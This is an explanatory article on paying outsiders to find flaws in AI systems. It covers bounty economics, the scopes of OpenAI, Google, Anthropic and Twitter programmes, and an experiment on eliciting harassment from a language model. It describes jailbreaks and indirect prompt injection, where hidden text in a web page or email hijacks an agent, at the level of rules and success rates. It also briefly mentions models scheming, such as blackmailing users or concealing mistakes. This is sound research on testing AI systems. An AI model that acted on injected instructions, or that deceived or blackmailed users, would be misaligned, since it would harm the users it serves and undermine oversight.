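# Paying outsiders to find flaws in AI systems: how reward size, anonymity and prize pools shape what is reported

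## How paid flaw hunting works, and what is different about AI

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in its products. The practice comes from software security. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson) counted 212 programmes on HackerOne and 99 on Bugcrowd, two companies that host them, by January 2019. AI companies have since adopted the practice, and some now also pay people to attack the AI models themselves and explain how the attack worked. OpenAI offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking leading companies' models, which means finding inputs that make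 them produce what their safeguards should prevent.

Hunters are outside people or teams who search for flaws in the hope of a reward. The organiser sets the rules and pays. Many organisers use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which advertises the programme, receives the reports and, for a fee, checks them. Both sides have reasons to want a middleman. Invalid and duplicate reports waste organisers' effort, while hunters are uncertain about their findings and rewards and are often disappointed, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023).

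### One report, from discovery to repair

Suppose a hunter notices that a shopping site lets any customer read another customer's orders. The hunter first checks the programme's scope, meaning the systems and types of flaw the organiser pays for, and then writes up the steps that reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do. The report then goes through triage, where analysts check whether it is real, new and serious. In programmes that HackerOne manages, the platform's own analysts read every report first and remove duplicates and invalid reports, according to its *The View from the Other Side*. The organiser's staff then confirm the severity and pass the flaw to their engineers.

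Organisers can pay a hunter before the flaw is repaired. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* tells them to reward a report once they have accepted it as a valid issue that needs fixing. On HackerOne, the hunter may test the repair before the organiser closes the report as resolved. The hunter then gains seven reputation points under the scheme in HackerOne's *Report States*. Hunters gain at most two points for a duplicate, meaning a flaw that someone else has already reported. They lose five points for a report with no valid flaw and ten for spam. If somebody later finds a way round the repair, that counts as a new report.

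In Walshe and Simpson's data, the average programme received 156 valid reports a year and cost about $84,000, or roughly $540 per valid report. Programmes paid $225 on average for low-severity flaws and $7,924 for critical ones. The average yearly cost was more than the $65,133 Walshe and Simpson estimated for hiring one extra software engineer in London, but less than the cost of hiring two.

### Who pays for an empty search

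A bounty pays only for results, so hunters bear the whole risk. A hunter who spends three weeks on a product earns nothing if they find no flaw, or if somebody else reported the same flaw the day before.

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A company that hires red teamers pays for their time whatever they find, so it bears the risk that they find nothing. Platforms also sell small jobs that pay for effort, such as HackerOne's "spot checks".

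In a contest, the organiser and the hunters share the risk. The organiser commits a prize pool, a fixed sum that participants divide under a published rule, and may end up spending it on mediocre entries, while each hunter may win nothing. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which asked the public for examples of problematic outputs, drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits, so about one entry in 75 won. These figures come from the first long treatment of AI safety bounties, Patrick Levermore's 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities.

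### The hunter's decision

Since hunters in a bounty work at their own risk, an organiser has to think about why anyone would start. A hunter will search if

*p* × *R* + *B* > *C* + *V*

where *p* is the chance of a valid find, *R* the reward, *B* the value of reputation and enjoyment, *C* the cost of the effort, and *V* the outside option: what the hunter could gain by doing something else. Take a high-severity flaw, for which Walshe and Simpson found an average payment of $2,610. A hunter who sees a one-in-five chance of finding such a flaw in two weeks can expect $522, which is poor pay for skilled work unless *B* is large or *V* is small.

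Before searching for flaws, a hunter's alternative is mostly other work. After finding one, the hunter has already spent the effort and can sell the flaw, publish it, exploit it or keep quiet instead of reporting it. Walshe and Simpson note that cybercrime markets may pay a similar price to a bounty. With AI, publicity is more likely than a sale to draw hunters away from reporting, since people already post many jailbreaks on social media. A programme therefore has to give hunters a reason to search and then a reason to report what they find.

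Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang put the first of these decisions into a formal model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024). As *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) restates it, an expert hunter looking for severe flaws chooses an amount of effort, α, to maximise

*K* × *P* × (*r* + *b*) − ½*c*α²

Here *K* is the probability that a severe flaw is still in the software at release, *P* the chance that this hunter finds it first, *r* the gain in reputation, *b* the bounty and *c* a weight for how costly the search is. The cost grows with the square of the effort, and the hunter stops where a little more effort would cost more than it adds to the expected reward. *P* depends on the hunter's effort relative to that of rivals, so when more hunters look for the same type of flaw, each of them works less, and doubling the number of hunters less than doubles the total amount of searching.

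This model puts reputation inside the bracket because hunters gain it only with a valid report. The simpler inequality keeps *B* separate because hunters can learn something or enjoy the work without finding anything. These benefits seem to matter a good deal to most people who sign up. Levermore cites HackerOne surveys in which users ranked learning above money, and reports that fewer than 1% of registered accounts had ever earned a cash prize. But earlier research cited by Walshe and Simpson found that money was the main motive among top users, and the top 100 on HackerOne had submitted more than half of the platform's vulnerability reports. A programme that offers only recognition may therefore receive many reports but fail to attract the hunters who find the most flaws.

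The chance *p* also falls as a search goes on. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) models the probability of each further find as a constant fraction of the one before. If that fraction were 0.8, a hunter certain of a first find would have a 41% chance at the fifth, and each search would still take effort. Eventually it makes sense to search somewhere new. This fits Walshe and Simpson's finding that some new programmes received as many as 20 valid reports a day, compared with a long-run average of one every two or three days.

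The organiser wants volume, quality and safety. Volume is the number of valid flaws that hunters report, and quality is how new, serious and usable the reports are. Safety means that findings reach the people who can act on them before they reach attackers, and that the hunting itself does no harm. A programme can do well on one of these and poorly on another. The ChatGPT Feedback Contest did well on volume, but one researcher whom Levermore consulted felt that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mainly blamed the contest's design.

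### Why AI flaws fit the software model badly

A bounty pays per flaw, so the hunter and organiser need to agree on what counts as one flaw. In ordinary software they usually can, because the fault sits in particular lines of code, the same steps normally trigger it, and changing those lines removes it. A flaw in an AI system can be much less specific. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the channels for reporting such flaws, defines one as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

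Some AI flaws behave like software bugs, e.g. an assistant that shows one customer another customer's files. Google's experience suggests that bounties can handle these. In the first year after Google extended its rewards to generative AI, hunters sent in over 140 reports, and about one in six led to a fix, a rate similar to that of Google's other products (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). But Google's rewards did not cover jailbreaks, and the difficulties mostly arise with flaws of that kind, where the problem is what the model can be made to write.

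One difference is that AI outputs vary from run to run, so the same input to the same model may expose a flaw one day and not the next. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who cannot tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, an analyst who tries twenty times has an 18% chance of seeing the flaw, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance. Under the ordinary rules in Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates*, a report is invalid if triage staff cannot reproduce the flaw from the information given, so an honest hunter can report a real flaw correctly and earn nothing. Missing details make flaws even harder to reproduce. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version and how the hunter accessed it, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

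Severity is also harder to settle. Software companies commonly use a ten-point scale that combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with how much damage would follow. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so there may be no victim, and the damage depends on what that person does with the answer and what they could have learned elsewhere. Companies differ over whether jailbreaks count. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found eight that excluded some AI issues because they had no demonstrable impact and seven that excluded them as expected behaviour. The policies mentioned jailbreaks eleven times, and only three vendors accepted them.

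Bounties go to the first person to report a flaw, so the organiser has to recognise duplicates. For software, HackerOne's rules let an organiser treat several reports as duplicates if a single repair resolves them all. That test does not work for jailbreaks, which can be varied endlessly through rewording, translation or a new cover story, because there is no single repair by which to group the variants. An organiser could end up paying for variants indefinitely, but calling them all duplicates gives hunters little reason to look for the next. One trick may also work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues point out that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the hunter has to notify each company separately.

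The most basic problem is perhaps that flaws in AI models are hard to repair, since the other problems would matter less if engineers could simply remove what hunters found. A company may have to retrain a model or add filters around it, and either can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google sends concerns about content to its product feedback channel partly because its safety teams need to respond with long-term training across the whole model. According to Levermore, slow repair deprives hunters of the quick feedback that keeps them engaged, gives companies less commercial reason to pay, and makes it hard to measure success by counting repaired flaws.

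OpenAI made the same argument when it opened its first bug bounty in April 2023. The programme ran on Bugcrowd and offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in OpenAI's services. OpenAI excluded model safety issues because, it said, they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". These included jailbreaks, hallucinations, and outputs containing harmful instructions or malicious code, unless the hunter could show an additional security impact on a service in scope. OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form, without pay, and promised safe harbour (an undertaking not to pursue researchers who follow the rules) for research on them. It has since opened programmes for safety issues, including a public bounty in March 2026 and a private one for jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards.

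The 2023 argument is a good one against paying a fixed price for each bad output, but a weaker one against paying outsiders at all. OpenAI itself wanted the unpaid reports because its researchers could use them to improve the model. If the reports have value, an organiser can pay for something other than individual outputs, such as a method that works across many requests or a set of examples that exposes one underlying weakness.

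### Levermore's case for AI safety bounties

Levermore, writing in the first half of 2023, conceded most of the difficulties but thought such programmes were worth trying. A single submission would rarely help make a model safer, but a large number could show a company which kinds of attack are common and easy, and striking examples could persuade policymakers that the dangers are real. Outsiders also have less reason than employees to go easy on a product, and a few would prove to be gifted testers who could be hired into the field.

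Levermore adds that bounties look cheap, at around $50 in prize money a year per hunter registered on HackerOne. That average understates the payment per successful hunter because it includes users who have never earned anything. HackerOne had a million registered users in 2021 and paid out $57 million. If fewer than 1% of those users had ever earned anything, the payments come to at least $5,700 for each person who had.

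The design Levermore favoured puts an independent body in charge. An organisation that already tests models for dangerous capabilities would publish thresholds, and anyone who got a model to cross one would earn between $1,000 and $1 million. Levermore expected a trial to cost about $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time. The report also suggests two formats for AI companies to run themselves:

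- An open contest in which a panel judges the entries and awards prizes of roughly $100 to $10,000. Levermore put the cost at $50,000 and a month and a half of work.
- A private week of testing for about twenty hunters who have passed background checks and signed confidentiality agreements. They would get access to unreleased systems, a few thousand dollars towards their stay and prizes of up to $100,000, for a total of $260,000 and four months of work.

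The staff estimates are rough (the tasks listed for the private week add up to six months), and there was little precedent to base them on, since only Twitter and OpenAI had run bounties for AI harms by then. Levermore also expected safety bounties to do less for AI than bug bounties had done for software, and doubted they would stay worthwhile as models became more dangerous.

The choice between these formats depends largely on how precisely an organiser can say in advance what will win. People who had run AI prizes told Levermore that exact criteria attract skilled entrants and vague ones put them off, as the inequality predicts, because a hunter who cannot tell what the judges want has to assume a lower *p*. Exact criteria are hard to write for AI flaws, however. Adam Gleave, the head of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, suggested to Levermore that the hunter could instead propose a weakness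 to demonstrate, and the organiser could name a price for it before the work began.

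## Deciding what earns money

Hunters mostly look for flaws that an organiser promises to pay for. In the inequality above, leaving a type of flaw out of scope sets *R* to zero, so only people who enjoy the search or want the credit still have a reason to look for it. Organisers can also discourage a search without forbidding it, by setting a stricter standard of proof, which lowers *p*, or by demanding more evidence, which raises *C*.

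In *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, Walter (2026) cites field evidence from software bug bounties that higher rewards draw hunters towards more valuable targets. Excluding issues from payment seems to steer people less reliably. In the rules of its first bounty, OpenAI put "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." above the model issues it would not pay for, presumably because people kept sending them. Someone who already has a jailbreak loses little by submitting it, and so has less reason to read the rules than someone deciding how to spend the next two weeks.

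### What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for

OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers harmful behaviour by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to get around account controls such as bans and limits on automation. Participants can earn up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

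The most exact rule concerns indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI pays if the hidden text can make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. An analyst can confirm such an attack quickly, because five attempts at a 50% success rate give a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. The rule also excludes attacks that succeed only once in thousands of scripted attempts.

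OpenAI's 50% success threshold excludes attacks that are unreliable but easy to spread. If text on a popular web page hijacks 5% of the agents that read it, and 10,000 agents visit, the attacker gains control of 500, but the flaw earns nothing. An attack that works 60% of the time but needs a tailored email for each victim qualifies, though it may do far less damage. The threshold therefore reflects how easily OpenAI can confirm a flaw more than how dangerous the flaw is. Luck also affects which attacks near the threshold qualify. If an analyst makes ten attempts, an attack that truly works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, while one that truly works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding five times or more.

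OpenAI may apply the rule less strictly than the announcement suggests. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes programme rules under which OpenAI accepts partial or probabilistic exploits if their impact is high and the hunter can show that the result was not a "one-off fluke". The web-page attack could qualify under these rules. But a hunter whose attack works 20% of the time cannot tell in advance which standard OpenAI will apply.

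OpenAI requires reports of harmful agent actions not listed in its announcement to show "plausible and material harm". This standard covers kinds of misbehaviour that nobody at the company had thought of. The word "plausible" matters because hunters are not allowed to demonstrate the harm on real people. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that any account used as a victim must be a test account belonging to the hunter, so hunters have to argue that what happened in a staged test could happen to a real person.

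The harm requirement excludes behaviour that is worrying mainly as a warning. An agent that conceals a trivial mistake from its user does no damage, for example, but the same habit could be serious in a more capable system. OpenAI's general rules also require a design or implementation issue that an attacker can abuse. On a strict reading, this excludes agents that go wrong without an attacker, but the Forum post lists agents that act without their user's proper understanding or confirmation among the cases OpenAI rewards.

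Another general rule may exclude more flaws than either of these. ITPro reports that OpenAI must be able to address a flaw through a clear set of recommended steps, because the programme exists "to reward for bug fixes", not general product improvements. An outsider can easily suggest that an agent ask for confirmation before sending money, but would find it much harder to say how OpenAI should retrain a model to stop following instructions in web pages. The rule therefore favours flaws in the software around the model over flaws in the model itself.

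OpenAI treats ordinary jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. This spares triage staff many low-value reports, but it also excludes jailbreaks that yield dangerous help, unless they fall within one of OpenAI's private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological weapons. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that few jailbreaks are likely to meet.

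OpenAI states no harm requirement in its rules on proprietary information, so a hunter who gets a model to reveal proprietary information related to its reasoning has a valid finding even if it could not harm any user. OpenAI asks for less proof when it is the likely victim, perhaps because it can judge the damage itself.

### The case for wider scopes

The Forum post argues that the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too narrow. It reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, several months before the public announcement, and that the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. It also suggests that too few people knew of the programme, or that OpenAI interpreted the rules to pay as little as possible. Outsiders cannot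 tell these explanations apart without knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected and why.

The post objects to the 50% test mainly because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A terrorist group seeking help with a weapon can keep trying a jailbreak until it works. At a 5% success rate, sixty attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This example does not quite fit the rule, since the 50% test applies to prompt injection and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks on other grounds. But the same reasoning applies to prompt injection, because someone who plants hidden instructions can try them on many victims.

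The post recommends a much lower threshold and suggests that a single success might be enough. This would admit the rare failures that the current rule excludes, but also lucky results from automated searches. An organiser could ask the hunter to report every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, and set the reward by the success rate, the number of people an attacker could reach and the damage to each. The 5% web-page attack would then earn a reward. Assessing reports this way would take more work than applying a pass mark, and the hunter would need to keep honest records.

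The post proposes that companies pay for almost any vulnerability that could do substantial damage and is not simply user error. Examples include help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and scheming by the model, such as blackmailing its user. The post also proposes paying for cases where a model complies with an obviously harmful request but gives incorrect information. Such cases could reveal a failure of the safeguards before the model's answers are accurate enough to be dangerous. They would also be easy to produce in large numbers, so the organiser would need a way to group them.

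Google, by contrast, pays for reports of agents taking harmful actions, leaks of private data, convincing phishing attacks, interference with other people's accounts and theft of a model's parameters, according to the post. Each of these has an identifiable victim other than the hunter, either another user or Google itself. Google excludes hallucinations and content that merely breaks its policies. Hunters can apply this distinction more easily than a test of "material" harm, but it leaves out harm to people outside the product, such as those a user might poison with the model's help.

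AI flaws are hard to repair, check and group, which explains much of why companies reward such a narrow range of findings but does little to justify vague rules. The post proposes that companies publish many examples of eligible and ineligible findings, with the reward for each and an explanation, including past reports where that is safe. This is its most useful proposal on the subject and one of the easiest to adopt. The examples would help hunters estimate *p* and *R* before they start and see whether a company treats people fairly.

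### A fixed test, a panel or a points table

An organiser can set a test instead of describing the harm it wants reported. The Forum post describes a separate OpenAI programme that offers $25,000 for a single jailbreak that gets the model past all five of its biological safety questions. Anthropic uses a similar test for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs. To qualify, hunters must find a new technique that makes the model answer a predetermined set of harmful biological questions in detail.

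A fixed test avoids some of the difficulties with paying for jailbreaks. The organiser pays for a method rather than for each output, so a hunter gains nothing by collecting many harmful answers with the same method. Both sides also know what counts as success, although someone still has to judge whether an answer is detailed enough, and automated graders make mistakes.

A test that requires success on all five questions can miss methods that are nearly universal. If a method has an 80% chance of succeeding on each question, independently of the others, it has a 33% chance of passing all five in a single run. With ten questions, the chance would fall to 11%. If the organiser pays only for a full pass, a method that works on four of the five questions earns nothing, even though it would be useful to an attacker. The test also gives hunters no reason to look at subjects it leaves out. If there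 are very few questions, a hunter can tailor the method to them. Anthropic once set a single question about biological weapons on a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, without promising any money. Success on that question would be weaker evidence that the method works widely.

A panel of judges can reward a harm that nobody foresaw, but hunters then have to guess what the judges will value. Twitter tried to combine a panel's flexibility with published criteria in its 2021 algorithmic bias bounty. The bounty covered a model that cropped images by estimating which part people would look at first. Users had complained in 2020 that it favoured white faces, and Twitter's own tests had confirmed that it did not treat everyone equally. Twitter published the code and gave people a week to find further harms.

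*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes the scoring. Entrants described the harm and its importance, gave qualitative and quantitative evidence, supplied code to reproduce the result and scored their own entry with Twitter's rubric. Unintentional harms, which arise from natural images, started with more points than harms that someone could cause with doctored ones. Within both groups, denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation started with more points than reputational, psychological or economic harm. Four judges then applied multipliers. According to Tech Brew (2021), scores also depended on the damage done and the number of users affected.

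Such a rubric sets how much each type of harm counts relative to the others. If stereotyping started at 20 points and economic harm at 15 (invented figures), an entry about economic harm would need multipliers a third larger to score the same. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, told Tech Brew that writing the rubric was the hardest task. Plenty of research classified harms, but very little broke them down into items and put a value on each. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the criteria had to be concrete enough for judges to compare entries but broad enough to allow for unexpected harms and methods. Twitter varied the points partly to draw attention to representational harms, which researchers had tended to neglect.

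The winning entry showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair, and also examined group photos that included people with disabilities. The third-place entry found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes. All three fit the categories to which Twitter had given the most points. The points may have guided people's searches, but the judges also used them to choose the winners, so it is impossible to tell from the prizes alone. Twitter also gave separate prizes for innovation and for how widely a finding applied, which let it reward entries that might not have scored highest overall.

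The contest drew many entries for its cost. Kayser-Bril's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* reports more than 30 entries for $7,000 in prizes, and quotes a member of Twitter's ethics team as saying that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". Five winners shared the money, and about 25 other entrants got nothing. Twitter noticed that several entries had identified similar harms. A bounty would have counted only the first of these, whereas contest judges could compare the quality of the evidence.

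The eligibility rules also had drawbacks. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* recounts that the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harms from AI, criticised Twitter for giving no reward or recognition to the people who had raised the original concerns. Their unpaid work had led to the contest but came before it opened. The League also warns organisers against valuing technical skill so highly that they exclude community advocates. Requiring code might have had that effect, though Twitter reports that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

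Twitter's cropping algorithm was also unusually easy to open to criticism. The company had begun to abandon automatic cropping before the contest started, so it could accept a long list of harms without repairing the model. Kayser-Bril calls the algorithm relatively unimportant and notes that opening the algorithm that ranks posts or matches users to advertisements would have been a much larger step. A company that used the same rubric for its main AI model would have to act on what people found.

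### Paying for variety

None of these formats does much to stop hunters from looking in the same places. In a bounty, hunters usually learn that a finding is a duplicate only after they have done the work. An organiser could tell people while they search how similar their findings are to earlier ones, and pay more for those that differ. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried this in two experiments, reported in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. That paper is an unfinished draft, but Walter's 2026 dissertation gives a fuller account.

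The team, from the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim, recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see harmful content. After a comprehension check, they held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. An automated moderation tool from OpenAI scored each reply from 0 (no harassment) to 1 (severe harassment).

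The researchers assigned participants at random to a control group or a novelty group. Those in the control group saw only the harassment score and received

fixed pay + bonus × harassment

for each chat, based on their highest-scoring reply. Those in the novelty group also saw a novelty score and received

fixed pay + bonus × harassment × novelty

with the bonus again depending on the best reply by that measure. Multiplying the scores means that a very original but harmless reply earns almost nothing, and so does a severe one that closely resembles an earlier reply.

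To compute novelty, the researchers used software to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the reply's meaning. Replies with similar meanings had similar lists. The software then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists) from the new reply to each earlier reply in the same experimental group. The novelty score was the smallest of these distances, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If earlier replies had all been about politics, one about sport would score highly. The comparison left out replies from the current chat, so participants could refine an idea without losing novelty at every step.

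In April the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so nobody in the novelty group could earn more than a control participant with the same harassment score. In July the researchers rescaled it to run from 1 to 2, so nobody in the group could earn less. For example, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a raw novelty score of 0.3 would earn a control participant 0.8 of the bonus. In the novelty group it would earn 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the bonus in April and 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 in July. Low pay might be the reason if the novelty group did worse in April alone, but that explanation would be much less likely if it did worse in both months.

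The researchers expected novelty pay to raise novelty-weighted harassment, meaning the harassment score multiplied by the raw novelty score. They took the reply with the highest product from each chat and averaged over each participant's three chats. The novelty group did worse both times, as the averages in Walter show:

| Average | April, control | April, novelty pay | July, control | July, novelty pay |
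|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Messages per chat | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Novelty-weighted harassment was 22% lower with novelty pay in April and 19% lower in July. One-sided tests for a decrease, the opposite of what the team predicted, gave *p*-values of 0.025 and 0.037. If the pay scheme made no difference, chance would produce a decrease at least this large about 3% or 4% of the time. Two-sided tests, which count differences in either direction, gave 0.050 and 0.074. Neither result is strong alone, but it helps that both experiments found a decrease. The fall in harassment itself is clearer, with two-sided *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.016, while novelty barely changed.

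Novelty scores tend to fall as the pool of earlier replies grows, so the team also compared the last 15% of replies, when one more addition to the pool makes little difference. The April gap was much wider among these, at 0.041 with novelty pay against 0.112 in the control group. The July gap was small (0.084 against 0.106) and not statistically significant. The evidence that novelty pay failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

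Low pay probably does not explain the July result. In the example above, a further 0.1 of harassment would have added 0.13 of the bonus under the July formula, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The novelty group therefore had more reason than the control group to seek severe replies, and sent nearly as many messages, but still received milder replies. But the July formula made novelty less important relative to harassment than it had been in April. Doubling the raw novelty score from 0.3 to 0.6 would have doubled the bonus in April but raised it by only 23% in July.

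The 2025 draft also reports that novelty pay was more efficient in April, meaning that it bought more novelty-weighted harassment per unit of bonus, and less efficient in July. Both results follow largely from the pay formulas. In April the organiser paid the novelty group in exact proportion to novelty-weighted harassment, so each unit of bonus bought one unit of it. In the control group, each unit of bonus bought an amount equal to the reply's novelty, around 0.37 on average. Novelty pay would therefore have looked more efficient in April even if it had not changed anyone's behaviour. In July the novelty group's figure was novelty divided by one plus novelty, or about 0.26.

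### Why variety was hard to buy

Participants responded only slightly to the novelty scores. Walter measures the spread of each group's messages as their average distance from the group's central point in the embedding space. The spread was greater in the novelty group in both experiments, at 0.924 against 0.921 in April and 0.925 against 0.924 in July. These differences are small but statistically significant, because there were thousands of messages. The two groups' central points also differed, but only by about 5% of the typical distance between a message and its own group's centre. The slightly greater variety in people's messages did not reliably make the model's best replies more varied.

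The novelty group looks better when replies with little harassment are excluded. Among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, average novelty in April was 0.425 in the novelty group and 0.406 in the control group. In July, the averages were 0.419 and 0.403. The novelty group also had higher novelty-weighted harassment above three of the four thresholds tested in April, but only above the strictest, 0.75, in July. The researchers conclude that novelty pay mainly increased the number of near-harmless replies, and recommend that organisers reward novelty only above a minimum level of harm.

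That recommendation is sensible, but these comparisons do not show that it would work. The pay scheme affected which replies passed the threshold, so those that passed in each group may come from different sorts of people. If novelty pay discouraged weaker participants, the average among the replies that passed could rise without anyone doing better. The average also does not show how many severe and distinct replies each group produced, which an organiser would want to know. A direct test would announce the threshold in advance and pay nothing for replies below it.

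Rehse and his coauthors think that participants struggled to pursue two goals at once. In support of this, people in the novelty group generally obtained less harassment than control participants even when they used the same broad type of attack. The novelty score also gave them little guidance, since it showed that a reply resembled an earlier one but not which areas remained unexplored. The researchers suggest showing participants a map of earlier findings, or asking them to explore widely first and concentrate on severity afterwards. The experiments cannot show whether the pay or the novelty score caused the worse results, because the novelty group differed from the control group in both.

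The novelty measure may be another part of the problem. An organiser usually wants to find different weaknesses, but the embedding recorded differences in the topics of the replies. A participant could use one method to obtain harassment about politics and then about sport, and both replies might score as novel. In the April experiment, average novelty was similar for every type of attack, mostly between 0.33 and 0.43, while average harassment varied widely. Novelty pay therefore gave people little reason to try a new method. An organiser who used this score for jailbreaks could end up paying repeatedly for the same weakness.

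Skill probably mattered more than the pay formula. Walter splits participants at the median of performance pay and finds that the upper half produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. Some of that gap is built in, because pay depended on the same scores, but the lower half still contributed very little. The novelty group did no better than the control group in either half. Most participants favoured direct, hostile approaches, which worked less well than indirect ones. The authors therefore prioritise choosing and training testers over refining the incentives.

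These findings may not carry over to professional hunters. The participants were lay people who earned on average £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in July, and they tested one weakly protected model for one type of harm. Experienced hunters may find it easier to look for flaws that are both severe and novel, and they would have weeks instead of about half an hour. They would also have more time to learn how to raise an automated score without finding anything useful.

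Walter knows of no earlier experiment on coordinating several human testers, so the closest comparisons come from research on creative work. The studies cited in the dissertation disagree about combined incentives. Speckbacher and Wiernsperger found that rewarding both novelty and usefulness can crowd one of them out, whereas Laske and Schroeder found that people innovated only when paid for both quantity and originality. Charness and Grieco found that money improved creativity in tasks with a specific goal but not in open-ended ones. Searching for flaws resembles both kinds of task, since the goal can be specific while the ways of reaching it are open-ended.

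## Setting the size of the reward

A higher reward makes more searches worthwhile, but an organiser also needs to know how many more flaws it will bring in. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 each for 100 flaws a year, and the elasticity is 0.2. If the organiser doubles the reward, hunters report 20% more flaws, or 120. The yearly bill rises from $100,000 to $240,000, so the 20 extra flaws cost $7,000 each.

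They cost much more than the new $2,000 reward because the organiser also pays an extra $1,000 for each of the 100 flaws that hunters would have reported anyway. The cost of each extra flaw is

new reward + old reward ÷ elasticity

or $2,000 + $1,000 ÷ 0.2 in this example. An elasticity of 1 would bring the cost down to $3,000, and an elasticity of 0.1 would push it up to $12,000. Even $12,000 may be a bargain if an attacker could do $100,000 of damage with the flaw, so a low elasticity is not in itself a reason to keep rewards low.

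### An estimate from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021) published the first academic estimate of this elasticity in *Hacking for good*. Ng worked at HackerOne, which supplied data on more than 50,000 valid reports to programmes it managed between August 2014 and January 2020. Each of the roughly 3,800 observations was the number of valid reports one programme received in one month.

Sridhar and Ng modelled that number as depending on the logarithm of the programme's average bounty, along with its age, the time the company took to resolve reports, the number of new programmes on the platform, and the company's industry, revenue and Twitter following. Because the model uses the logarithm, each doubling of the bounty adds the same number of reports. In their main results, a doubling was associated with about half a report more per month. The median programme received four valid reports a month,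 so the elasticity is just under 0.2. The elasticity falls to about 0.14 in the strictest version, which compares each programme only with itself over time and controls for whether it was public. Sridhar and Ng give the range as 0.1 to 0.2.

Some of the factors in this model both affect the number of reports and are affected by it. Slow responses may put hunters off, for example, but a flood of reports also slows a company down. Sridhar and Ng therefore replaced the response time with a prediction based on the company's response time three months earlier, which this month's reports could not have affected. They similarly replaced the number of new programmes with a prediction based on the number of data breaches made public over the previous nine months. But they did not do this for the bounty, which matters most for the elasticity. If companies raise their bounties when reports fall, money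 will look less effective than it is.

The model also leaves out severity. Severe flaws are scarcer and earn more, so a month with two severe reports can have a higher average bounty than a month with ten trivial ones. For this reason, Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low. The estimate also depends on how they measured the bounty. When they used the median bounty in dollars and compared each programme with itself, the link between bounty size and the number of reports was weak and no longer statistically significant.

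A programme's age mattered more than its bounties for the number of reports it received. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, other things being equal. By Sridhar and Ng's figures, a company would have to multiply its bounties by more than 40 to make up the difference. That calculation extrapolates far beyond any increase in the data, but it suggests that higher bounties alone will not keep an old programme productive. Adding new products to the scope will probably help more, because it gives hunters code that nobody has searched.

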